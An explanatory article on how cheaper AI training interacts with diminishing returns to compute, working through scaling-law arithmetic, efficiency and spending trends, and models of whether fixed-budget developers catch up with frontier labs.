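# How cheaper training changes the diminishing returns to scale in AI

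## Training costs, scaling curves and the two meanings of "steeper"

Diminishing returns to scale in AI means that each further multiplication of a training budget tends to improve a model less than the one before. Training is the stage at which a developer sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, by running the model over a very large body of data and correcting its errors step by step. More computation in training improves models in a fairly regular way, so the leading developers have spent heavily on it, and the most advanced models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Meanwhile, training has also become cheaper, because a dollar buys more computation and better methods get more out of each computation.

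If extra money buys less and less, and everyone's money goes further each year, then a lab with a thousand times the budget should end up with little advantage over a small developer. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) reaches roughly this conclusion with a short mathematical model. But the largest labs also benefit from cheaper training, and they keep raising their budgets. Whether small developers catch up depends on several things that are easy to confuse, starting with what a training budget buys.

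### Compute, loss and the scaling law

Researchers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI lists it as the largest known run.

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or a piece of one, in its training text. Its loss is the average penalty for those predictions: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, so lower is better. As compute grows, loss falls along a curve that a simple formula describes well. Gundlach and colleagues use this version, with numbers from earlier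 fits to language models:

L = L0 + A · C^(−α), where L0 = 1.7, A = 1070 and α = 0.155

C is training compute in FLOP. L0 is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, because human text is partly unpredictable. A loss of 1.7 is about what one would get by guessing among five or six equally likely tokens every time. The rest, A · C^(−α), is the reducible loss. It shrinks as compute grows, and the scaling exponent α sets how fast.

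Every tenfold increase in C shrinks the reducible loss to 10^(−0.155), or about 70%, of its previous value, so the absolute reduction gets smaller each time. The table below applies the formula to four sizes of training run. Its dollar figures assume 10^18 FLOP per dollar, based on Epoch AI's estimates for Grok 4 ($500 million for 5 × 10^26 FLOP).

| Training compute (FLOP) | Approximate cost | Reducible loss | Total loss | Loss removed by the last tenfold increase |
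|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $1 million | 0.204 | 1.904 | 0.087 |
| 10^25 | $10 million | 0.143 | 1.843 | 0.061 |
| 10^26 | $100 million | 0.100 | 1.800 | 0.043 |
| 10^27 | $1 billion | 0.070 | 1.770 | 0.030 |

Multiplying compute by ten from 10^24 FLOP lowers the loss by 0.061 and costs an extra $9 million. Another tenfold increase, from 10^25 FLOP, lowers it by only 0.043 and costs an extra $90 million, so the return per dollar drops about 14-fold. Halving the reducible loss takes about 87 times the compute from any starting point. In this formula, returns diminish from the beginning, whereas talk of AI "hitting a wall" might suggest that they start to diminish at a particular size of run.

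A difference of 0.043 in loss could still be important. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a tiny difference in loss can hide a large difference in ability. For example, only a small share of tokens in ordinary text depends on elementary mathematics, but a model must have learned the rules of arithmetic to predict them.

### What makes training cheaper

The formula doesn't include dollars, and it treats a FLOP in 2026 like a FLOP in 2017. Effective compute fixes the second problem by adjusting training compute for improvements in algorithms and data since a reference year. Hernandez and Brown (2020) gave an early version of the idea in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They imagined researchers matching the models of 2018 just by scaling up those of 2012. Between those years, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, and better methods cut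 the compute needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, by a factor of 25. Multiplying the two, they estimated that effective compute had risen 7.5-million-fold.

Training efficiency, E, is the effective compute that one dollar buys, so a developer that spends S dollars gets C = E × S. Efficiency rises when hardware gets cheaper and when algorithms and data get better. Lower cloud prices and less idle time on the chips have smaller effects. The growth of C therefore depends mainly on three annual rates: improvement in hardware, improvement in algorithms and data, and growth in spending.

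Hardware progress is the easiest to measure. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar grew by only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The estimate uses purchase prices and the peak speeds in manufacturers' specifications, so a developer's actual gain on a given training run may be quite different. Gundlach and colleagues assume growth of 40% a year, which is within Epoch's interval.

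The rate for algorithms and data is much harder to know. The usual method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute over time, and fit a line through them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the resulting savings at 2- to 6-fold a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold. The 60-fold figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which averages the trends at many capability levels using subjective weights. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold, and acknowledges that the guess might be different on another day.

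The estimates are uncertain partly because labs often keep their training compute secret, models reach top scores on benchmarks too quickly to support a long trend, and some fits rest on a handful of models. It is also unclear what the estimates measure. The Epoch AI essay suggests that much of the gain comes from better data rather than better algorithms, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the gain between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that save more on larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues assume a gain of 2.8-fold a year, near the bottom of the range. If the true figure is closer to 10-fold, their model greatly understates how fast training is getting cheaper.

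Frontier training costs are growing 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026. The Hindustan Times reports the same Epoch AI figure as the trend since 2020. This is consistent with the institute's other estimates. Compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and if hardware performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold a year, spending has to grow about 3.4-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.49) to make up the difference. Gundlach and colleagues do the same division with their own hardware rate and get 3.57.

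Older figures are lower. Epoch AI's longer series has costs growing 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. That series counts only the energy and a share of the hardware's price for the final training run. It omits salaries, although research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4. Companies' total compute bills, which include the cost of serving customers, are growing 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

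### Why costs fall and rise at once

Training gets cheaper every year in the sense that reaching a given loss costs less. The cost of the largest training run still more than triples every year, because its developers want a better result than the previous year's largest run achieved.

Suppose the largest run this year costs $100 million. At the cautious rates of Gundlach and colleagues, 1.4-fold a year for hardware and 2.8-fold for algorithms, efficiency grows 3.9-fold a year. A developer could then match this year's result for about $26 million next year and about $6.5 million the year after. Meanwhile, if spending grows 3.5-fold a year, the largest run will cost $350 million next year and about $1.2 billion the year after. After two years, the frontier lab spends 12 times as much and gets nearly 190 times the effective compute. With the 10-fold guess for algorithms and data instead of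 the 2.8-fold rate, matching this year's result would cost about $7 million next year.

Past training runs show the same pattern. Epoch AI estimates that, in 2023 dollars, GPT-3 cost $2 million to train in 2020, GPT-4 cost $40 million in 2023 and Grok 4 cost $500 million in 2025. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the cost rose 250-fold and the compute about 1,600-fold, so each dollar bought a little over six times as many operations. That is an increase of about 1.44-fold a year, almost exactly the hardware trend. At Grok 4's price per operation, GPT-3's training run would have cost about $300,000, even without any improvement in algorithms or data.

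A developer can use an efficiency gain to cut costs or to improve performance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes an access effect, in which more developers can afford a given level of performance, from a performance effect, in which a given budget reaches a higher level. On a graph of performance against investment, the access effect shifts the curve to the left and the performance effect shifts it upward, but these are two descriptions of the same movement. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures this movement both ways, as the fall in compute at fixed capability and as the rise in capability at fixed compute.

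### Training, downloading and renting

The costs discussed so far are for training a model, but most people who use AI never train one. They can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run, and pay for the hardware to run it. They can also rent a model that stays on its owner's machines and pay for each token. Someone who rents the best model in the world for a few cents has access to it, but is no closer to being able to build it, and loses that access if the owner withdraws the service.

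Training cost depends on the size of the model and the amount of data, while the cost of running a model depends mainly on its size, so Gundlach and colleagues model the two separately. In their account, a user whose running costs fall tenfold can run a model ten times larger. Such a model takes about a hundred times the compute to train, because developers who train efficiently increase the data along with the size. The user benefits from that extra compute without paying for it. Once the user can afford to run the best existing model, however, cheaper running brings no further gain in performance. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year for a fixed benchmark score. Evidence that small users are catching up in the models they can run therefore doesn't by itself show that small developers are catching up in training.

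### Steeper curves and steeper diminishing returns

"Steeper" can have two opposite meanings in discussions of diminishing returns. On a graph of capability against compute, where each step to the right is a tenfold increase in compute, the slope at any point shows how much capability the next tenfold increase adds. If the curve gets steeper at that point, the next increase adds more, so diminishing returns have become weaker. But a person who says that cheaper training will "steepen the diminishing returns" presumably means that returns will fall faster, which would make the curve flatter.

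Gundlach and colleagues also try their model with an older exponent for reducible loss, 0.057 instead of 0.155. If both curves start at a reducible loss of 0.204 at 10^24 FLOP, ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.025 with the older exponent and by 0.061 with the newer one. The curve with the larger exponent is steeper, so extra spending lowers the loss more, though returns diminish on both curves.

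The slope of a scaling law also depends on how the loss is plotted. If the vertical axis shows reducible loss on a logarithmic scale, the scaling law is a straight line, with the same slope at every budget, because each tenfold increase removes the same 30% of the reducible loss. If the axis shows the loss itself, the line becomes a curve that flattens out, because each 30% is taken from a smaller remainder. Both graphs are correct, but a reader who has seen only the straight line might think there are no diminishing returns.

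It is safer to speak of stronger and weaker diminishing returns, and to say at what budget. Diminishing returns get stronger if, at a given budget, a further doubling of spending buys less than it did before training got cheaper. They get weaker if it buys more. With the wording settled, there are still three separate questions to ask about cheaper training:

1. Does the curve that relates capability to compute keep its shape?
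2. Does the slope at a given budget change?
3. Does the gap between two budgets change?

These are easy to confuse. In the simplest case, better methods shift the whole curve to the left without changing its shape. But because the curve bends, the slope at any given budget may well change. A developer with $10 million to spend can therefore get a different return from the next doubling of its budget, even though the scaling law has the same shape as before.

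The slope is the improvement one developer gets from its next doubling of spending, while the gap is the total improvement between a small budget and a large one. The gap also depends on facts that no scaling curve includes, such as whether both developers get the savings and whether their budgets change. If the larger lab doubles its spending every few months and the smaller lab never does, the gap between them can grow for years even though each doubling improves performance less than the last.

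## What happens when training gets cheaper for everyone by the same factor

Suppose that training gets cheaper for every developer by the same factor, that budgets stay the same, and that each developer can use only the models it trains itself. None of these assumptions is quite true, but they separate the effect of cheaper training from other changes. Even under these assumptions, cheaper training can make diminishing returns stronger or weaker, and can help a small developer catch up or leave it further behind, depending on the shape of the curve that relates capability to compute.

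### The access effect and the performance effect

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown model this case in two steps. Hardware turns an investment of i dollars into a compute budget of b operations, b = f_h(i). Algorithms then turn that compute into performance, p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions rise over time, so the same investment yields better performance each year. They define performance as something directly measurable, such as loss on a test set, and capabilities as the real problems that a model can solve. Capabilities may appear more abruptly than performance improves.

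In 2017, it cost over $1,000 to train a model to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard dataset, with 93% accuracy. By 2021, it cost $5. Many more people could then afford to train such a model, which is the access effect. A developer that still had $1,000 to spend could presumably do better than 93%, which is the performance effect. Both terms come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which is about data rather than compute.

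Pilz and colleagues then imagine three developers: a large investor at the frontier, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. A useful ability, "Capability X", appears once performance passes a threshold. At first none of them can reach it. As training gets cheaper, the large investor reaches it first, then the company, and finally the individual. But by the time the individual has Capability X, the other two have moved well past it.

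Pilz and colleagues conclude that large investors can keep their lead even as capabilities spread, unless performance has a ceiling. Classifiers of handwritten digits, for instance, have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so the leader has almost nothing left to gain and everyone else can catch up. The ceiling can also be practical. If a voice-controlled device only needs to recognise a fixed set of commands, understanding rare words better won't make it more useful. They add that returns may diminish so quickly that the effect resembles a ceiling, but they don't specify how quickly that would have to be.

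"Keeping a lead" could mean staying in first place or preserving the size of the lead. The large investor certainly stays in first place, because it has more money and uses the same methods, so it always gets a better result. In some fields only first place counts. For example, a trading algorithm that is slightly faster than its rivals can take most of the profit. For most purposes, however, the size of the lead matters too, and the model does not determine it without more information about the curve. Pilz and colleagues describe their graphs as conceptual and make no claim about the slopes. Heim and Pilz's summary of the work, *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, calls it "far from clear" how competition between developers will evolve.

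### A test for stronger or weaker returns

Let capability be P = f(C), where effective compute C = E × S is training efficiency times spending. Here, E must rise by the same factor for everyone. This assumption is slightly stricter than that of the model by Pilz and colleagues, which requires only that every budget buys better performance than before.

On a logarithmic scale, multiplying becomes adding, so log C = log E + log S. If training becomes ten times cheaper, the curve of capability against log spending shifts left by a factor of ten and keeps its shape. A developer with the same budget is then a factor of ten further along the curve. The developer's next doubling of spending buys more capability than it used to if the curve is steeper there, and less if it is flatter.

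The same result follows from a little calculus. The value of a further dollar is

dP/dS = E · f′(C)

When E rises, two things happen. Each dollar buys more effective compute, which raises the value of the dollar. But the developer already has more compute, so each further unit adds less, and f′(C) falls. To see which effect is larger, differentiate with respect to E:

d/dE (dP/dS) = f′(C) + C · f″(C)

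The right-hand side is positive exactly when P is convex in log compute, meaning that each tenfold increase in compute adds more than the last. (The second derivative of P with respect to ln C is the same expression multiplied by C.) So, at a fixed budget, cheaper training raises the return to a further dollar if the curve is convex in log compute and lowers it if the curve is concave. If the curve is a straight line in log compute, the return stays the same. For example, when training becomes ten times cheaper, the same budget buys ten times as much compute, which makes a further unit of compute one tenth as valuable, but a further dollar buys ten times as many units.

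Multiplying a developer's data does not always raise the marginal value of data, contrary to a claim by Tucker and colleagues. They considered two ways in which better methods might stretch a developer's data. The methods might act like a fixed amount of extra data, changing performance from f(d) to f(d + c), or they might multiply the data the developer has, changing performance to f(a × d). They argued that the first lowers the marginal value of data, because returns diminish, and that the second raises it "because of the chain rule". The first claim is right. In the second case, the chain rule gives a marginal value of a · f′(a × d). The factor a raises this value, but f′ is smaller at the larger amount of data, and the chain rule alone doesn't determine which effect is larger. If performance grows with the logarithm of data, for example, the two effects cancel and the marginal value doesn't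 change.

The test also applies to the gap in capability between two developers. When training gets cheaper by the same factor for both, they move the same distance along the curve. The gap widens if the curve is steeper at the larger developer's budget than at the smaller one's. This is always true if the curve is convex throughout that range, and never true if it is concave. The return to a doubling is a special case of this gap, since it is the difference in capability between a budget of S and a budget of 2S.

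All of this concerns a fixed budget. At a fixed level of performance, cheaper training always makes further progress cheaper. If training becomes ten times cheaper, lowering the loss from 1.904 to 1.843 costs an extra $900,000 instead of $9 million. Someone making this comparison will say that cheaper training weakens diminishing returns, while someone thinking of a developer with $1 million to spend may say the opposite, and both can be right.

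### Two developers when training becomes ten times cheaper

Suppose one developer can afford 10^24 FLOP (about $1 million) and another can afford 10^26 FLOP (about $100 million). If training becomes ten times cheaper, their effective compute rises to 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, and the larger developer still has 100 times as much. The table shows how the gap between them changes on several measures of capability. These are illustrative calculations, not measurements of real developers.

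| Measure of capability | Smaller developer | Larger developer | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss (lower is better) | 0.204 → 0.143 | 0.100 → 0.070 | 0.104 | 0.073 |
| Linear in log compute, 20 points per tenfold increase | 20 → 40 | 60 → 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Square root of compute, smaller developer starting at 1 | 1 → 3.2 | 10 → 31.6 | 9 | 28.5 |
| S-shaped score, midpoint at 10^27 FLOP | 0.1% → 1% | 9% → 50% | 9 points | 49 points |
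| S-shaped score, midpoint at 10^24 FLOP | 50% → 91% | 99% → 99.9% | 49 points | 9 points |

The first row uses the scaling law of Gundlach and colleagues. Both developers' reducible loss shrinks to 70% of its previous value, so the gap between them does too. Diminishing returns also get stronger for each developer. Doubling a $1 million budget now lowers the loss by only 0.015, when it would have lowered it by 0.021 before the change.

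The second row follows an example from *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. If an innovation doubles efficiency, a developer can reach 40% for $5 million, which is the access effect. A developer who still spends $10 million now reaches 46%, which is the performance effect. On a straight line, every budget gains the same six points, so the gaps between developers stay the same. *Three Observations*, an essay by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, describes a similar relationship, in which a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". But a percentage can't keep rising in a straight line forever. After two tenfold gains in efficiency, the developer spending $100 million would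 solve 100% of the tasks, and the line would have to bend.

On the square-root measure, the gap grows 3.2-fold, the square root of ten. This measure has diminishing returns in the ordinary sense, because a developer needs four times the compute to double its result. But it is convex in log compute, so cheaper training makes an extra dollar more valuable at every budget and widens the absolute gap. Diminishing returns to each dollar therefore aren't enough for small developers to catch up. The ratio between the two developers stays at ten to one, so nothing has changed for someone who cares about ratios.

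The last two rows use a score equal to C ÷ (C + M), where M is the compute at which a model scores 50%. Plotted against log compute, the score follows an S-shaped curve that is convex below the midpoint and concave above it. Cheaper training helps the larger developer much more if the test is still hard for both, because the larger one is about to enter the steep part of the curve, but the smaller one gains more if the larger one has nearly mastered the test. The gap is widest when the midpoint lies halfway between the two developers' compute on the logarithmic scale. With the midpoint at 10^27 FLOP, the gap peaks at 82 points after training has become 100 times cheaper, when the smaller developer scores 9% and the larger one 91%. If training gets another 100 times cheaper, the gap falls back to 9 points.

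Real measures include examples of all these shapes, as Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, describe.

### Do leaders keep their lead unless there is a ceiling?

The absence of a ceiling, the condition that Pilz and colleagues give, matters but isn't quite the right condition. If a score can't go above 100% and both developers keep improving towards that limit, the gap between them must eventually close. But the S-shaped score has such a ceiling, and the gap on it can still grow from 9 points to 82 before it begins to shrink. A small developer might wait many years for the ceiling to help.

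A lead may not last even when capability has no ceiling. Suppose capability grows with the square root of log compute. It never stops growing, but it is concave in log compute, so each tenfold gain in efficiency narrows the gap between two fixed budgets, and the gap approaches zero. Pilz and colleagues say that fast-diminishing returns can act like a ceiling, but they leave vague how fast is fast enough. Returns diminish fast enough to narrow the gap when each tenfold increase in compute adds less capability than the one before.

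A ceiling on a score may also hide an important difference between systems. Tucker and colleagues consider a system that performs a task correctly 99% of the time and so completes an average of 99 tasks before its first error. A system that is right 99.9% of the time completes 999. If users care about the number of tasks between errors, the last 0.9 percentage points matter a great deal, and a developer close to the ceiling may still be far behind.

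### Steady progress over time

A graph of AI progress by year can look quite different from a graph of progress by dollar. Suppose a developer spends the same amount every year while efficiency grows by a constant percentage each year. The logarithm of its effective compute then rises by the same amount every year, so a graph of its results over time has the same shape as a graph of its results against log effective compute.

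At the rates that Gundlach and colleagues assume, efficiency grows 3.9-fold a year, so reducible loss falls by about 19% a year with no increase in spending. But diminishing returns get stronger, because doubling spending always removes the same 10% of reducible loss, and there is less of it each year. For the developer with $1 million, doubling spending would lower the loss by 0.021 this year but by 0.017 next year.

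Lu (2025), in *The Race to Efficiency*, gives a formula for progress over time. If L0 is the loss after an initial year of training, the loss after t more years is L0 × R(t), where

R(t) = (1 + (2^(γt) − 1) / (γ ln 2))^(−κ)

Here γ is the number of times efficiency doubles each year, and κ is the scaling exponent, which Lu sets at 0.048. The expression in the outer brackets is the total effective compute the developer has accumulated, as a multiple of the first year's. Lu measures efficiency per unit of energy rather than per dollar and holds electrical power constant, so all growth in compute per year comes from efficiency.

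Lu's main example starts with 100,000 AI chips, which reach a loss of 1.0 in the first year. The target is a loss of 0.68, at which a model gives the correct token a probability of about 50%. Without efficiency gains, reaching the target takes about 3,000 times the first year's compute, which means running the same chips for 3,000 years or 300 million chips for one year. If efficiency doubles every two years, as the number of transistors on a chip historically did under Moore's law, the same chips reach the target in about 20 years. With two doublings a year, close to the rate that Gundlach and colleagues assume, Lu's formula gives about six years.

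So steady efficiency gains can sustain progress despite diminishing returns. But Lu's phrase "near-exponential progress" sounds too strong for the slow case, where efficiency doubles every two years and the loss eventually falls by less than 2% a year.

Lu also compares a developer that has 10,000 chips and three efficiency doublings a year with one that has 150,000 chips and two doublings. Both reach the target in about five years. The smaller developer catches up only because Lu gives it faster efficiency gains. If both had two doublings a year, the smaller developer would reach this target, and any later one, about two years after the larger developer.

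The formula's clearest weakness is that it applies the power law to the whole loss, which can therefore fall to zero. The scaling law of Gundlach and colleagues has a floor of 1.7, which would put a target of 0.68 out of reach. Losses depend on the text and on how a model divides it into tokens, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the formula still needs a floor. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) adds one and applies the formula only to the loss above it. It also corrects the earlier paper's expression for κ in terms of the separate exponents for model size (α) and data (β), from α/(α + β) to αβ/(α + β). The mistake doesn't affect the earlier timelines, because Lu took the value of κ from published fits.

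The exponent matters much more. The later paper uses 0.063 instead of 0.048, and Gundlach and colleagues use 0.155 for reducible loss. Reducing a quantity to 68% of its starting value takes about 3,000 times the compute with an exponent of 0.048, about 460 times with 0.063, and only 12 times with 0.155. If efficiency doubles every two years, Lu's formula gives waits of about 20, 15 and 4.5 years. The figure of 3,000 years therefore depends heavily on the exponent of 0.048, which Lu applies to the whole loss rather than the part that training can remove.

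The pace of efficiency gains is uncertain too. Lu gives two historical rates. Hernandez and Brown found that efficiency doubled every 16 months for image classifiers, or 0.75 doublings a year. The cost of running a model that matches GPT-3.5 on a broad knowledge test fell more than 280-fold in two years, or about 4.1 doublings a year. In the original example, the wait would be 14 years at the first rate and about three at the second. But the second rate is for the cost of using models, not training them, and Lu acknowledges that the two rates aren't directly comparable.

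Another assumption has a fairly small effect on the results. Lu adds up compute across years, as if each new model could build on all the computation that went into its predecessors. Developers sometimes reuse parts of older models, but they may train a new one from scratch. If only the latest year's compute counts, the 20-year wait becomes about 23 years, and the six-year wait barely changes.

Lu also assumes that better methods don't change the scaling exponent, so they reduce training costs by the same factor at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives reason to doubt this, since it attributes most of the recent gains to methods that help larger runs more. If so, the curve changes shape as well as position, and the convexity test is no longer sufficient by itself.

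Constant power is the least realistic assumption for a frontier lab. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that frontier training compute grew close to 5,000-fold over the period it covers, while algorithmic progress shared across the industry raised efficiency only 7.5-fold. Some of that growth in compute came from better chips, which Lu would count as efficiency. But if hardware performance per dollar grows by 40% to 49% a year, cheaper hardware alone would take more than 20 years to multiply compute by 5,000, so most of the increase must have come from higher spending. Lu's formula therefore describes a developer with a fixed budget better than it describes a frontier lab.

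## Whether a fixed budget catches up over time

A fixed-budget developer improves only because training gets cheaper. A frontier lab gets the same savings and also raises its spending every year. Gundlach and colleagues model both developers and find that the lab's advantage doesn't last, at least when measured by loss. The gap widens for several years before it closes.

### The model

Both developers start with $1,000, which buys 10^20 FLOP at the paper's assumed price. Efficiency grows 3.92-fold a year for both (1.4 for hardware × 2.8 for algorithms). The fixed-budget developer keeps spending $1,000 a year. The frontier lab multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold a year (3.92 × 3.57).

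Putting both amounts of compute into the scaling law and subtracting gives the gap in loss after t years:

Gap = A · C0^(−α) · [3.92^(−αt) − 14^(−αt)]

The irreducible loss L0 is the same for both developers, so it cancels. Both start with a reducible loss of A · C0^(−α), which is about 0.85 for a $1,000 run. The bracket is a difference of two decaying exponentials. With α = 0.155, the fixed-budget developer's reducible loss falls by 19% a year and the frontier lab's by 34%. The gap starts at zero because the two losses are equal, rises to a single peak, and then shrinks toward zero as both reducible losses approach zero.

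It is easier to see why the gap must close if the formula is written another way:

Gap = (fixed-budget developer's reducible loss) × (1 − 3.57^(−αt))

The second factor is the share of that loss the lab's extra spending removes. This share rises quickly at first, to 63% after five years, but it can't exceed 100%. Even a lab with unlimited money can't lead by more than the small developer's remaining reducible loss, which shrinks by 19% every year.

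### When the gap peaks

The gap stops growing when both losses are falling at the same speed. The frontier lab's reducible loss always falls by a larger percentage, but it is a percentage of a smaller number. Let q be the yearly growth in efficiency and s the yearly growth in the lab's spending. Setting the derivative of the gap to zero gives

s^(αt) = ln(q·s) / ln(q)

and therefore

t = ln[ln(q·s) / ln(q)] / (α · ln s)

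With q = 3.92 and s = 3.57, the ratio of logarithms is 1.93, and the gap peaks after 3.3 years at 24% of the reducible loss that both developers started with. Gundlach and colleagues call this an "inflection point", but it is the maximum of the curve. The true inflection point, where the gap is closing fastest, comes at exactly twice that time, or 6.7 years. An MIT Sloan article about the research puts the peak at roughly five years, which doesn't match the formula with the paper's main parameters.

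Time is measured from when the small developer's budget was last enough to train a state-of-the-art model. GPT-2, for example, cost perhaps $25,000 to $50,000 to train in 2019, so the paper dates the largest advantage over a developer with that budget to the early or middle 2020s.

According to the formula, the gap in loss peaks when the frontier lab is spending about 70 times as much as the fixed-budget developer, whatever the date. Beyond that ratio, the gap shrinks as long as the lab keeps increasing its spending at the assumed rate. Grok 4 cost about $500 million, so by this rule its developer's lead over anyone with a fixed budget below about $7 million is already shrinking.

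That threshold depends heavily on the scaling exponent. With the older value of 0.057, the gap peaks after about nine years (the paper rounds this to ten), and the lab must spend about 100,000 times as much before the gap begins to close. The $7 million threshold falls to about $5,000. Gundlach and colleagues write that their conclusions don't depend significantly on such choices. This is true of the eventual convergence, but whether the gap peaks after three years or nine matters a great deal to someone planning for the next five.

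### What happens when efficiency grows faster

If efficiency grows 7.84-fold each year instead of 3.92-fold, and the frontier lab's spending grows as before, the gap peaks after 2.4 years instead of 3.3, and the peak falls from about 24% to 18% of the initial reducible loss. The gap is also smaller at every date after the start, because doubling the yearly growth factor multiplies the gap by 2^(−αt). These figures and those in the two tables below are calculated from the paper's formula.

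| Years since budgets were equal | Frontier lab's spending | Gap at the paper's rates | Gap with efficiency growth doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3,600 | 14% | 13% |
| 2 | $13,000 | 21% | 17% |
| 3 | $46,000 | 24% | 17% |
| 5 | $580,000 | 22% | 13% |
| 10 | $340 million | 10% | 4% |
| 15 | $200 billion | 4% | 1% |

In this model, faster efficiency gains help the fixed-budget developer catch up, even though the frontier lab gets the same gains. This agrees with the convexity test, since each doubling of compute reduces loss by less than the one before.

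An early peak in the gap doesn't by itself mean the small developer is doing well. If the lab's spending growth doubles instead, the gap also peaks earlier, after 2.9 years, but at 32% of the initial reducible loss. The next table compares these cases with other published growth rates.

| Case | Efficiency growth per year | Spending growth per year | Gap peaks after | Peak gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
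| Paper's rates | 3.9-fold | 3.57-fold | 3.3 years | 24% |
| Paper's rates, exponent of 0.057 | 3.9-fold | 3.57-fold | 9.1 years | 24% |
| Efficiency growth doubled | 7.8-fold | 3.57-fold | 2.4 years | 18% |
| Spending growth doubled | 3.9-fold | 7.1-fold | 2.9 years | 32% |
| Rates in Fogelson and colleagues | 3.8-fold | 3.0-fold | 3.5 years | 22% |
| Epoch AI's estimates | 14.9-fold | 3.5-fold | 2.0 years | 14% |

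A July 2026 follow-up by the same research group (Fogelson and colleagues) uses a slightly lower rate for hardware and a lower rate for spending, which barely change the result. The last row combines Epoch AI's figures for hardware and training costs with its best guess of a 10-fold yearly gain from algorithms and data. If that guess is right, the gap is much smaller than the original paper implies. The guess has an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. The peak gap would be 27% with a 2-fold gain and 9% with a 50-fold gain.

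A fixed-budget developer can also catch up in loss while falling further behind in time. It passes through the same levels of effective compute as the frontier lab, but at 52% of the speed at the original rates and 55% at those of Fogelson and colleagues. At the original rates, after ten years it has reached the point the lab reached after 5.2 years, so it is 4.8 years behind. After twenty years it is almost ten years behind. The gap in loss still closes because the lab's later years of progress lower the loss so little. Doubling efficiency growth raises the relative speed to 62%, so the delay still grows, but more slowly.

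Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the years around the peak could be a "governance window", when a few large developers have a clear lead and regulators can focus on them. Faster efficiency gains would make that lead smaller and start its decline sooner.

### Running models on a fixed budget

The paper also considers a user who trains no models but has a fixed budget for running them, which in its example is one cent per million tokens.

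Based on the slowest of several published trends in token prices, Gundlach and colleagues assume that falling costs let this user run a model 9 times as large each year. Because the training data grow along with the model, a model 9 times as large takes 81 times as much compute to train. Better training algorithms multiply this by 2.8, so the effective compute used to train the user's model grows about 227-fold a year, compared with 14-fold for the frontier model.

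The user therefore gains on the frontier by a factor of about 16 each year. Someone who could at first run only a model with a millionth of the frontier's effective compute would catch up in about five years and run the best existing model from then on. A fixed-budget developer never fully closes the gap, because it has to pay for all of its own training compute.

The paper acknowledges some double counting, since better training algorithms also help lower running costs. But even without the extra factor of 2.8, the user still gets 81-fold growth, far above 14-fold. With the factor included, the user gains on the frontier whenever the affordable model grows by more than √5, or about 2.2-fold, a year.

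Later price data mostly exceed that threshold. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues measured the price of reaching a given benchmark score, which is a harder test than the price per token because newer models often write much more before they answer. They found that this price fell 5- to 10-fold a year on average. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. A user who wants near-frontier performance therefore benefits much more than the average suggests. But the cost of running whole benchmarks stayed flat or rose over the same period because the newest models were larger and reasoned for longer, so a fixed budget may not buy the best model in the year it appears.

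Longer reasoning may not give large budgets a new way to stay ahead. Gundlach and colleagues adopt an earlier hypothesis that computation used to produce an answer can substitute for computation used in training, so that halving one and doubling the other leaves performance unchanged. Under that hypothesis, extra reasoning multiplies effective compute and has the same diminishing returns. They add that reasoning might prove qualitatively different.

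### The evidence from MMLU-Pro

To test the model for running costs, Gundlach and colleagues used scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of advanced knowledge with ten possible answers per question. They took the scores from a public leaderboard run by the company Artificial Analysis. For each date, they compared the best score of any AI model with the best score among those that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens. The gap shrank quickly, as the model predicts, although they had expected expensive reasoning to keep the top AI models further ahead.

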